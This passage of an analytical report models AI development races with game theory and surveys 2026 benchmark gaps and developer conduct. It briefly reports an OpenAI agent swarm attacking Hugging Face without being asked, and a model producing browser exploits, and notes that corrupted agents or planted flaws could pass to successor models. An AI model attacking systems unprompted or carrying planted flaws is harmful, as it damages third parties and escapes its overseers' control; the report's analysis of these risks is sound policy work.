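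The threat depends on whether sabotage would prevent a larger expected loss than retaliation would cause. As an invented example, suppose the follower thinks the leader's project has a 50% chance of dominating it, and counts being dominated as a loss of 100. Sabotage would stop the project 60% of the time, and the expected loss from retaliation is 20. Sabotage then prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30, which is more than 20, so it is worthwhile.

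| | Chance the project would bring dominance | Chance sabotage works | Expected saving | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 50% | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| Follower is less sure what the project is | 25% | 60% | 15 | 20 |
| Leader has hardened its sites | 50% | 30% | 15 | 20 |
| Retaliation would be worse | 50% | 60% | 30 | 40 |

In each of the last three rows, the follower does better by leaving the project alone. A leader that knows this has no reason to be deterred. Critics of the proposal have focused on these three weaknesses.

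The first difficulty is detection. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a rival can count data centres from space, but the same buildings serve ordinary customers, and a decisive advance might be an idea that needs little new hardware. A follower that can't tell what the leader is doing may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest watching for the point at which AI systems begin to do AI research without people, which they expect to speed up progress sharply. But companies hand over research to AI gradually, so states would find it hard to agree on when a company had reached that point.

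Escalation is a harder problem. A nuclear state can be patient because it can retaliate after an enemy strikes. Sabotage is useful only before the leader succeeds, so a follower that waits may lose its chance. The leader may also treat a strike on its data centres as an act of war. Most experts attribute Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, to the United States and Israel. It did not start a war, but it only delayed Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran was the weaker side. A follower that sabotaged a stronger country would have more to fear from retaliation.

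The leader can also protect its work from attack by moving equipment underground, spreading the work over many sites or keeping copies of the model weights. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that rivals could rely on sabotage the way nuclear states rely on their missiles.

Hardening creates a further danger, which can be seen by reading the table's rows as different years. Suppose the follower is in the starting case today but expects the leader to finish hardening its sites next year. Sabotage is worth 30 now but will be worth only 15 then. The follower therefore has a reason to strike early, even if it would have preferred to wait and learn more about the project. This is Hobbes's anticipation, except that the weaker party is now the one that has to act before it is too late. Jaede's peaceful equality would need both sides to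 stay vulnerable and to expect to stay that way.

In Hobbes's late dialogue on English law, a lawyer says that mutual fear may keep nations quiet for a time, but "upon every visible advantage they will invade one another". Grewal warns against treating this as Hobbes's own opinion, because Hobbes had little respect for lawyers. The remark still describes well how deterrence by sabotage could fail. Fear would keep the peace only until one side saw that it could sabotage the other's project safely, or that it could finish its own.

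Sabotage is also mainly an option for states. Two companies in the same country are subject to a common power that can punish one for wrecking the other's data centre, even if that power does nothing to slow their race. A trailing company can hire the leader's staff or study its products, but it can't credibly threaten to destroy them.

### Coalitions of followers

Hobbes's other route, confederacy, is open to companies as well as countries. Those that are behind can pool their chips, share research or publish their models' weights so that others can build on them. They can also refuse to supply the leader. The most advanced chips depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and many of those chips are made in Taiwan, so a country with no important AI model of its own may still be able to slow down the country with the best one.

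Hirshleifer's model can show when combining forces helps. Suppose the leader has 160 units and two followers have 20 each. All three spend on fighting, and the followers either act separately or merge their efforts.

| Decisiveness (m) | Followers' combined share if separate | Followers' share if united |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 23% | 30% |
| 4 | 9% | 15% |

At m = 1, an alliance adds nothing, because only total spending matters. As m rises and the conflict becomes more decisive, separate followers do much worse, and an alliance recovers part of the loss. Confederacy is therefore most useful when determination alone achieves least. Even so, at m = 4, two allied followers with a fifth of the resources do not come close to equality and would need more members to do so.

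Weak parties may find it easier than strong ones to attract coalition partners. *Too Big to Prevail* (2021) reports an experiment on coalitions that divide a prize only after winning it. A member can then demand a larger share than it was promised, and a strong member is well placed to do so. The results supported the researchers' prediction that strength could therefore become a disadvantage. Potential partners have the same reason to doubt a leading AI developer that offers to share its benefits after it has won. Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies would have to convince its members that the country with the best AI would still keep its promises once it no longer needed their help.

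Followers who form a coalition still quarrel among themselves. Each would like the others to do the work of resisting the leader, and each has to worry about how they will divide what they gain. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that forming groups tends to reduce the severity of conflict, but that an all-inclusive group is generally not the most efficient arrangement if managing its internal disputes uses up substantial resources. Larger groups would do better if members could commit in advance to a rule for sharing the gains, but they have trouble making such commitments without a common power to enforce them.

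The leader can exploit this by offering one follower access to its models in return for leaving the coalition. That follower may accept, especially if it expects the others to leave too. Hobbes's confederates join forces because they are "in the same danger", but followers no longer share the same danger if the leader can protect some while threatening others.

A country leading in AI may unite its rivals if it frightens them enough. Bull observes that mankind as a whole has never had an external enemy to unite it, but the countries behind in AI would have one if the leader seemed close to irresistible power. They would still have to agree and act in time, and if the leader moved fast, they might not have long enough to negotiate.

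### Whether AI could close both routes

Until now, rulers have had to trust guards who could betray them, and great powers have had to worry about other powers combining against them. A leading developer with very capable AI might be able to reduce both dangers. It could use AI to find and fix weaknesses in its software, watch for spies and replace many of the employees whom a rival might bribe. It might also detect a hostile coalition early, or become productive enough that a boycott would do it little harm.

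In the contest with 120 units against 80, giving A an advantage in fighting raised its share from a half to three quarters and halved the resources it put into fighting. An AI that defends better than the followers' systems attack would have this effect. The weaker side could devote nearly all its resources to sabotage and theft and still end up with a smaller share.

But AI also creates new ways to attack the leader. A leader that uses AI agents for its work must give them access to its systems, and an enemy that corrupts those agents may get further than it could by bribing an employee. If AI trains its own successors, a flaw that a saboteur plants in one model might pass to the next. The followers have AI too, and an attacker needs to find only one weakness. Even if the balance between attack and defence favours the leader in software, its power stations could still be exposed.

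The leader would also have to protect itself from attacks that don't depend on AI. A nuclear-armed country with poor AI could still destroy the leader's cities unless the leader found a way to stop its missiles, and Fearon doubts whether even superintelligence could do that. As long as such a country exists, the leader's advantage makes it safe from almost everyone, but Hobbes's test requires it to be safe from everyone.

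Great powers have long been safer than small ones, but a leader that closed every route by which weaker rivals could threaten it would have the irresistible power that Hobbes attributed to God alone. The years just before that point would be dangerous, because the followers would see their means of resistance disappearing and would have to decide whether to use them while they still worked. The leader would know this and might try to disarm them first.

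## The assumptions that decide which prediction holds

In all four views, developers weigh what they could win against what they could lose. The predictions differ mainly because the views rest on different assumptions about the race. The most important assumptions are about who suffers from a disaster, what second place is worth, whether rivals can see the gap between them, and whether the follower can close it.

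### Who bears the disaster

A disaster is a private risk if it harms only the developer that skipped precautions, and a shared risk if it harms every competitor. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) start with the private case in *To regulate or not*. Developers have to complete W rounds of work to win a prize B. A safe developer pays for precautions and completes one round's work per round. An unsafe developer pays nothing and works s times as fast, but with probability p a setback wipes out everything it has earned. Nobody starts ahead, so a developer can get a lead only by skipping precautions.

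If the prize is large and close, it outweighs what developers earn along the way. The table gives a developer's average gain per round as a multiple of B/W.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Safe** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% when s = 1.5. Han and colleagues also consider developers who copy whoever is doing well. Among them, safe behaviour spreads more easily than unsafe behaviour only if the top row of the table adds up to more than the bottom row, which requires p to be above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe behaviour takes over even though everyone would gain if everyone were safe. With five developers, the 78% threshold rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, which then wins.

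In Han and colleagues' model, when the prize is close, developers are no more careful if a disaster also destroys their rivals' earnings. A safe developer facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize, so it has almost nothing left for a disaster to destroy.

In a very long race, where regular earnings matter more than the prize, sharing the risk makes developers less careful. Suppose precautions cost 1 per round, the market is worth 4 per round, and nobody inspects. Developers that start safe and then copy their rival's last move hold their own against unsafe ones if p is above 25% and the risk is private. If the risk is fully shared, p must be above 50%, because care protects a developer less when a rival's accident can ruin it anyway.

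The same thing happens when there is a leader and a follower. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of shared risk, the leader's safety level is D/e, where D is the visible gap and e is the winner's advantage. If a disaster instead ruined only the winner, and the loser always kept 1 − e, the follower would undercut a leader with safety level s only if s − D were above 1 − e. The leader could then choose a safety level of 1 − e + D. With e = 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety level would be 0.6 instead of 0.2. A follower gives up more by gambling when second place is safe than under shared risk, where a reckless leader endangers second place too.

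The prediction also depends on who can cause a shared disaster. In the basic model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), only the winner can, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In an extension, the loser's precautions also matter. If neither state knows how capable it is and enmity is 0.9, giving the loser as much influence on safety as the winner lowers both states' safety levels by 45%, unless they were already at the maximum. Each state's precautions slow it down, but part of their benefit now goes to its rival if the rival wins. A leader therefore has less reason to be careful when the follower can cause a disaster without winning.

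### What second place is worth

The winner's advantage can change the outcome of a race even if the gap stays the same. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formula for a visible gap of 0.2. The follower's safety level comes from Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose model gives the same results when luck plays no part.

| Winner's advantage | Leader's safety level | Follower's safety level | Chance of disaster |
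| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 80% |

A gap between leader and follower can allow total safety when second place is nearly as good as first, but the same gap leaves an 80% chance of disaster when losing is as bad as a disaster. The follower's precautions also shrink faster than the leader's. So the same gap could fit the first view or the second, depending on what the follower expects to happen if it loses.

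In Stafford and colleagues' model, a larger gap can even make the race more dangerous when enmity is high. Enmity will be high if the follower expects the leader to use its victory to dominate, as the third view predicts. A leader that talks about domination may therefore lose some of the safety its lead would otherwise provide.

The leader could try to make second place more attractive. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower gives up one kind of technology in return. The pact is self-enforcing, but when being first is very valuable, it prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and follower.

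Gan's model of three evenly matched labs can separate two causes of racing. The labs compete for the commercial prize, and each lab counts only a third of the hazard they all share.

If the prize went to a lab chosen by lottery, speed would no longer help a lab win it, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. But if each lab first had to count all the harm from its own research, the probability would fall to 33% with the contest still in place. Then removing the contest would supply only 39% of the total reduction.

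The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the harm will accept three times as much harm for the same gain. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference between racing and a common rule. If racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 44%, and the shared hazard becomes the larger cause.

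These percentages come from Gan's assumptions, not from measurements of real labs. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into capability research. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the other motives could not explain. With that strength fixed, reducing the prize from 50% to 25% of what the labs stand to gain lowers the risk from 75% to 49%.

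### Whether rivals can see the gap

A leader can choose more safety because of a large lead only if it knows about that lead. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both teams can see each other's capability, a leader at 0.9 chooses total safety against a rival at 0.1, but a safety level of only 0.2 against a rival at 0.8. If each team knows only its own capability, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives the leader a safety level of 0.9/(1 + 0.5) = 0.6 in both cases.

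Hiding capabilities therefore makes a leader more careful in a close race and less careful in an uneven one. The average effect depends on enmity and on μ, the highest capability a team can have. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. The table gives the average chance of disaster with two teams.

| Enmity | μ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
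| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

When teams know only their own capabilities, only the weak ones skimp on safety. A weak team wins only if its rival is also weak, which becomes unlikely as μ rises. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also skimp on safety if their capabilities are close. The race is safest when teams don't know any capabilities, including their own, because a weak team then can't infer that it needs to gamble.

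Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to this model, with a parameter m that sets how decisive a lead in performance is. In their main example, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones if m is above 6 and safer if it is below. At m = 6, a state that is 0.1 ahead in performance wins about 65% of the time. When m is below 6, luck matters more, so states gain less by cutting corners to pass a close rival, and openness helps mainly by showing states that are far apart how large the gap is.

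Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of hidden capabilities with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly because it thought it was behind. In 1961, when it had 40 intercontinental missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had four.

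That supports the claim that beliefs about the gap can drive a race even when they are wrong. But the United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning that it was ahead. Fear of being behind can't explain the later buildup.

Fudenberg and Koh find secrecy more harmful. In an extension of their model, two equally advanced firms are pacing along the safety threshold. Each firm sees its rival's new internal AI model only after a delay L, when the rival deploys it and it begins to earn money and create risk. A firm that secretly starts racing can therefore build a lead before its rival responds, and the rival can't close that lead by racing later.

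The length of the delay matters only when the danger is in a middle range. Below that range, firms won't keep pacing however short the delay is, and above it they can keep pacing however long it is. Within the range, they can keep pacing only up to a maximum delay. Suppose the hazard is constant above the threshold and the other numbers match the earlier example, so that the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. Fudenberg and Koh's formula then gives a maximum delay of about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, and 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal systems.

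In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions only once, so they can use information to judge how close the race is but not to respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep choosing, and each needs to know whether the other is still holding back. Secrecy about a developer's capabilities can therefore reduce risk, while secrecy about its actions makes restraint harder to sustain. In practice, it may be difficult to reveal one without the other.

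### Whether the follower can catch up

A leader's choices also depend on how long its lead would last if it slowed down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion of the leader's ideas. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

Suppose a follower is 80 points behind a leader that has just stopped improving. The follower gains 2 points a month from its own research, and diffusion closes 10% of the remaining gap each month, which is 8 points in the first month. Diffusion adds less as the gap shrinks, so the follower takes about 16 months to catch up, rather than the 8 it would take at a constant 10 points a month.

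In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. For both figures to hold, diffusion has to close 10.6% of the gap each month and supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. The six- and 12-month figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the diffusion rate is inferred from that scenario rather than observed.

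With these numbers, the leader can slow down a lot without being overtaken. At the same capability and date, the follower's own research is about 13% as fast as the leader's work at full speed, so the follower will never overtake a leader that stays above 13% of its full speed. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months and continues its safety research, the probability of a global catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. These probabilities are based on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries, perhaps by using its AI for defence.

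A leader that slows down for safety at the wrong time can make the world less safe if a follower is close enough to catch up. One rule in the model caps the leader's monthly risk, which slows the leader mainly near the end, when its systems are most capable. Without a follower, this rule lowers the leader's probability of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. With a follower racing, it raises the global probability from 80% to 97%, because the follower has time to catch up while both have very dangerous systems.

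Slower diffusion would help the leader. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to nearly 15. But very fast diffusion could stop a race, because there would be no lead to win. In Gan's model, three labs that all published all their research immediately would slow to the pace of the common rule.

The leader and follower might instead agree to pause together. In Gan's model, computing power keeps doubling every six months during a pause, so a secret project that starts later can use more of it. The gap in capability stays the same, but the time a cheating follower needs to close it falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

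In the example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1, and cheating is worth 3.2 if the other country doesn't respond in time. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%. As the time to respond shrinks, keeping the chance that high requires more monitoring. After 18.9 months, the monitoring would cost more than the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperation, so the agreement can no longer hold.

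More equal countries have even less time. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months without any diffusion. At the same monitoring cost, an agreement between the two can't begin, though halving the cost would make one possible. If the countries are level, a country that cheats gets ahead immediately, so an agreement can work only if a small lead would not be decisive. If a country needed a 12-month lead to dominate, the agreement could last 12.4 months.

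Gan's model is closer to Hobbes than Fudenberg and Koh's main model is, where equality can encourage restraint. In Gan's model, countries may cheat in secret, and a lead may give one country control over the other. Equality is more dangerous under those conditions because each country has little time to respond to a surprise.

### The models compared

The table includes models from the earlier discussion of each view. Where nobody starts ahead, the predictions apply to developers that are level.

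| Model | Who bears a disaster | Value of second place | Is the gap visible? | Can the follower catch up? | Leader | Follower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Everyone | Varies with enmity | Varies | No | More careful as a visible gap grows | Cuts corners, more so as enmity rises |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Everyone | Lower profits | Yes, or after a delay | Yes, if the leader slows | Slows if danger is high, or moderate and the lead is small | Races until level |
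| Roussel and colleagues | Everyone | Varies with winner's advantage | Yes | Can win by luck | Pauses if far ahead and afraid of catastrophe | May race for a small chance of winning |
| Stafford and colleagues | Everyone | Varies with enmity | Yes | Yes | May deploy early to forestall the follower | Gambles if capable and hostile enough |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Everyone | Varies with enmity | Varies | Can win by luck | Careful if it knows it is far ahead | Cuts corners if the race is close, or if it knows only that it is weak |
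| Han and colleagues | The unsafe developer, or everyone | Almost nothing if the prize is close | Nobody starts ahead | Nobody starts ahead | Cuts corners unless the risk is very high | Same as leader |
| Gan, on prizes | Everyone | No prize, but keeps its business | Nobody starts ahead | Nobody starts ahead | Races unless a common rule binds all labs | Same as leader |
| Gan, on agreements | Everyone | Less control | Yes, but monitoring may miss secret advances | Yes, in 12 months if the leader stops | Can slow down for a limited time | Races unless an agreement holds |
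| Tan | Everyone | Nothing, unless the winner shares | Beliefs about safety matter more | Yes, soon | Deploys first if it thinks its rival less safe | Same as leader |
| Hirshleifer | No disaster | A share of the output | Yes | Can take part of what the leader produces | Spends a smaller share on fighting | Spends a larger share on fighting |

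## How large the leads in AI are and how long they last

Several of these predictions depend on the size of the gap, so applying them to real developers requires knowing roughly how far apart they are. The best public figures come from groups that test AI models. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were close together on these tests, with Meta, Amazon and the leading Chinese developers clearly behind.

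### The gaps in points and months

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score, the Intelligence Index. The table uses the version the company introduced on 27 October 2026.

| Model | Developer | Score | Points behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 | 3 |
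| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 | 5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 46 | 19 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek and Z.ai (China) | 32 | 33 |

The top score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and the next two follow from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The Chinese scores date from 27 October, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, Kimi was 12 points behind and the other two were 26 behind. Chinese developers have since released new models, so the table may overstate how far they trail the leader.

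A model's overall score also hides how much its performance varies by task. Of the models that Artificial Analysis compared in October, Kimi scored highest on a test of work in a computer terminal, with 67%. But on a test of scientific research tasks, it scored 34%, compared with 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Amazon and the French company Mistral compete partly on price and openness. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, at ten times the cost. Ergo and Mistral's Large 4 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

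Points are hard to interpret without knowing how fast the best models improve. An index from the research group Epoch AI helps measure this by combining many tests into a scale that covers several years. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest models of November 2025, scored 154. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), a gain of 20 points, or about 1.7 a month.

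In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on Epoch's index with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At a rate of progress of 1.7 points a month, that three-point gap put Google a little under two months behind. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was roughly level with Fable 5.2 when it was released.

The clearest estimate of how many months Chinese developers are behind the frontier covers only cybersecurity. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on a version of Epoch's index restricted to that field, the highest score of any open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and its GPT-5.5 162 in April, so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The best Chinese model may also be closer to the frontier than the best open-weight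 one, since Moonshot had not yet published Kimi's weights.

Gan assumed a six-month lead in the example where a leader can slow down for a limited time without losing its place. The three leading American companies are much closer together, so the predictions for close races apply to them.

### How often the lead changed

First place on the Intelligence Index moved between companies twice between the start of September and the end of November 2026. Anthropic held it in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and in late October with Claude Opus 5.5. Google took it with Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026) and lost it to Claude Fable 5.2 less than three weeks later.

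In April, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shared first place with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026). By the end of September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put it 23 points below Google's new model. A company that had not improved its model since April would therefore have fallen far behind, but Google quickly closed most of the gap with a single release.

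Epoch's index gives a different history, in which OpenAI led early in the autumn, shared the lead with Anthropic in October and lost it in November. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra five points behind Fable 5.1.

Indexes often disagree on the order of closely matched models because each gives different weight to mathematics, coding and other skills. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although it judged the model poor at software engineering. A company that wanted to believe it was ahead could usually find a ranking to support that belief.

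### Why public rankings can mislead

Changing the tests can change the measured gap between developers. At the end of September, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53 on the Intelligence Index. Four weeks later, they scored 57 and 50 on the new version. The gap between the leader and the best Chinese open-weight developer also grew when the version changed, from 3 points to 12. Neither increase shows that any developer had pulled ahead in the meantime. Harder tests may have revealed differences that the old ones missed, and more of the new questions are private, which makes it harder for developers to prepare their models for them.

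Meta's position changed even more. In early September, its Muse Spark 1.3 scored above GPT-6 Astra. On the new version, GPT-6 Astra was 13 points ahead of Muse Wonder, which Meta had introduced in October as one of its most capable models.

Some gaps may also be smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a range of about 151.5 to 158.4, which is wider than most of the gaps between leading companies. Two models with overlapping ranges can still differ reliably if the same tests raise or lower both scores. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer method that, for this reason, compares models directly.

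A model's score also depends on how much computing power it uses to answer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the Intelligence Index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is larger than the gap between Anthropic and Meta in the table. Two developers with equally good models could therefore get very different amounts of work from them if one had many more chips.

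Benchmarks, the field's standard tests, are also an imperfect guide to how well models do useful work. Epoch AI gave six models tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index. In an earlier round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did about equally well at this work, although they were three points apart on the index.

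Rankings usually leave out models that developers have not released, and this is the most serious problem for judging who could dominate whom. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, so for two weeks most people were using a weaker model than Google had. Other models stay private for longer. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008.

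An unreleased model might give its developer a much larger lead than the public scores show. But rivals have unreleased models too, so counting Anthropic's private models but not theirs would exaggerate Anthropic's lead. Keeping models private also lengthens the delay that makes secret racing easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### What could widen or narrow the gaps

AI that helps with AI research could turn a small lead into a large one, because the leader has the best AI to help build its next model. In November 2026, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research.

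This compares Anthropic with its own past. If its rivals have sped up just as much, they may be no further behind in time. The answer also depends on diffusion. Suppose diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, as in Gan's model, and that this share is 10%. The speeds in the table are invented.

| Leader's points per month | Follower's own points per month | Lasting gap | Follower's delay |
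| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 10 points | 5 months |
| 4 | 2 | 20 points | 5 months |
| 4 | 1 | 30 points | 7.5 months |
| 20 | 1 | 190 points | 9.5 months |

In the first row, the gap settles at 10 points, because at that size diffusion adds one point a month to the follower's progress, enough to match the leader's pace. The leader takes five months to cover 10 points, so the follower is five months behind. If both developers double their speed, the gap in points doubles but the delay stays the same. If only the leader speeds up, the gap and the delay both grow.

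The delay in this example stays under ten months however fast the leader becomes. But nine months of very fast progress could be enough to take AI from a useful research assistant to a decisive weapon. A lead that looks stable when measured in months may therefore become more dangerous if progress accelerates.

Diffusion could also slow down. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could accelerate other developers. If leaders keep more of their methods and models private, followers will have less to learn from. In the first row of the table, halving diffusion would double both the gap and the delay.

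Google's experience gives some reason to doubt that AI is already speeding up its own development everywhere. In October 2026, according to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually large improvement to more computing power and organisational investment. By the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

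Both companies' findings can be correct, because the companies measured different things and one may have started using AI effectively before the other. If Anthropic had gained a lasting advantage from its speed-up, Google would probably have found it harder to take first place in October. Google's result is only weak evidence against such an advantage, though, because the models released in October reflect research from earlier months.

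The gap in computing power is clearer between countries than between companies. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. The amount the world adds each quarter doubles every nine months. If the shares stay the same, the absolute difference will grow very quickly even though the ratio won't change. American export rules are meant to preserve this advantage.

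Chinese companies can reduce the disadvantage by renting chips abroad or smuggling them in. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that about $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. Stewart also reports that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain, so its access to computing power may be less secure than its current share suggests.

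Falling prices help followers. Stewart describes research finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. A follower can therefore soon afford capabilities that only the leader had before, although the leader can spend the same savings on better ones.

Open weights spread capabilities even to groups that could never train a frontier model. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox web browser for about $1,000 each. It found the flaws by analyzing security fixes that had not yet reached users. An AI system can therefore be dangerous even when it is months behind, contrary to race models in which a follower does no harm until it catches up.

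### Whether any of these leads is decisive

One company's lead over the next has recently lasted weeks or a few months. The American lead over China looks more durable, because first place moved only between American companies throughout the autumn and because the United States has much more computing power. The gap of six or seven months in cybersecurity is moderate, but a single estimate can't show whether it is growing.

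None of these figures shows a decisive advantage over the others combined. Fable 5.2's three-point lead means it did slightly better on a set of tasks. That lead doesn't measure whether Anthropic could stop OpenAI, Google and several governments from acting against it, and a 19-point lead over a Chinese model doesn't measure whether the United States could disable China's nuclear weapons.

A developer with a small benchmark lead could still have a decisive advantage if it had found one important capability that its rivals lacked, such as a reliable way to break into their military networks. Detecting such an advantage would require testing the leader's systems, including any it had not released, against real defences and assessing how quickly its rivals could respond.

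## How leading and trailing developers and governments have behaved

Each of the four views predicts conduct that outsiders can look for. In the table, the United States is the leading country and China is the follower.

| View | Among companies | Among countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The leader takes more care | The leading company adds precautions or slows down, especially if its lead is large | The United States gives up some speed for safety |
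| The follower gambles | Trailing companies test less, disclose less and release sooner | China relaxes its safety rules to catch up |
| The leader presses for dominance | The leading company tries to stop rivals from catching up | The United States restricts what China can buy |
| The weaker side can still threaten the stronger | Followers copy the leader's models or join forces | China retaliates where the United States depends on it |

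The leading American companies are at most a few months apart, so their behaviour is weak evidence about what a company with a very large lead would do. The American lead over China, which is mainly in computing power, is a better test.

### What Anthropic has done alone

Anthropic had the top model on the Intelligence Index in September 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet.

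His plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The first step is the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others.

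A company that lets outside evaluators in gives up some privacy but very little speed. So in September Anthropic was willing to let outsiders check its work regardless of what its rivals did, but its plan for slowing down depended on those rivals.

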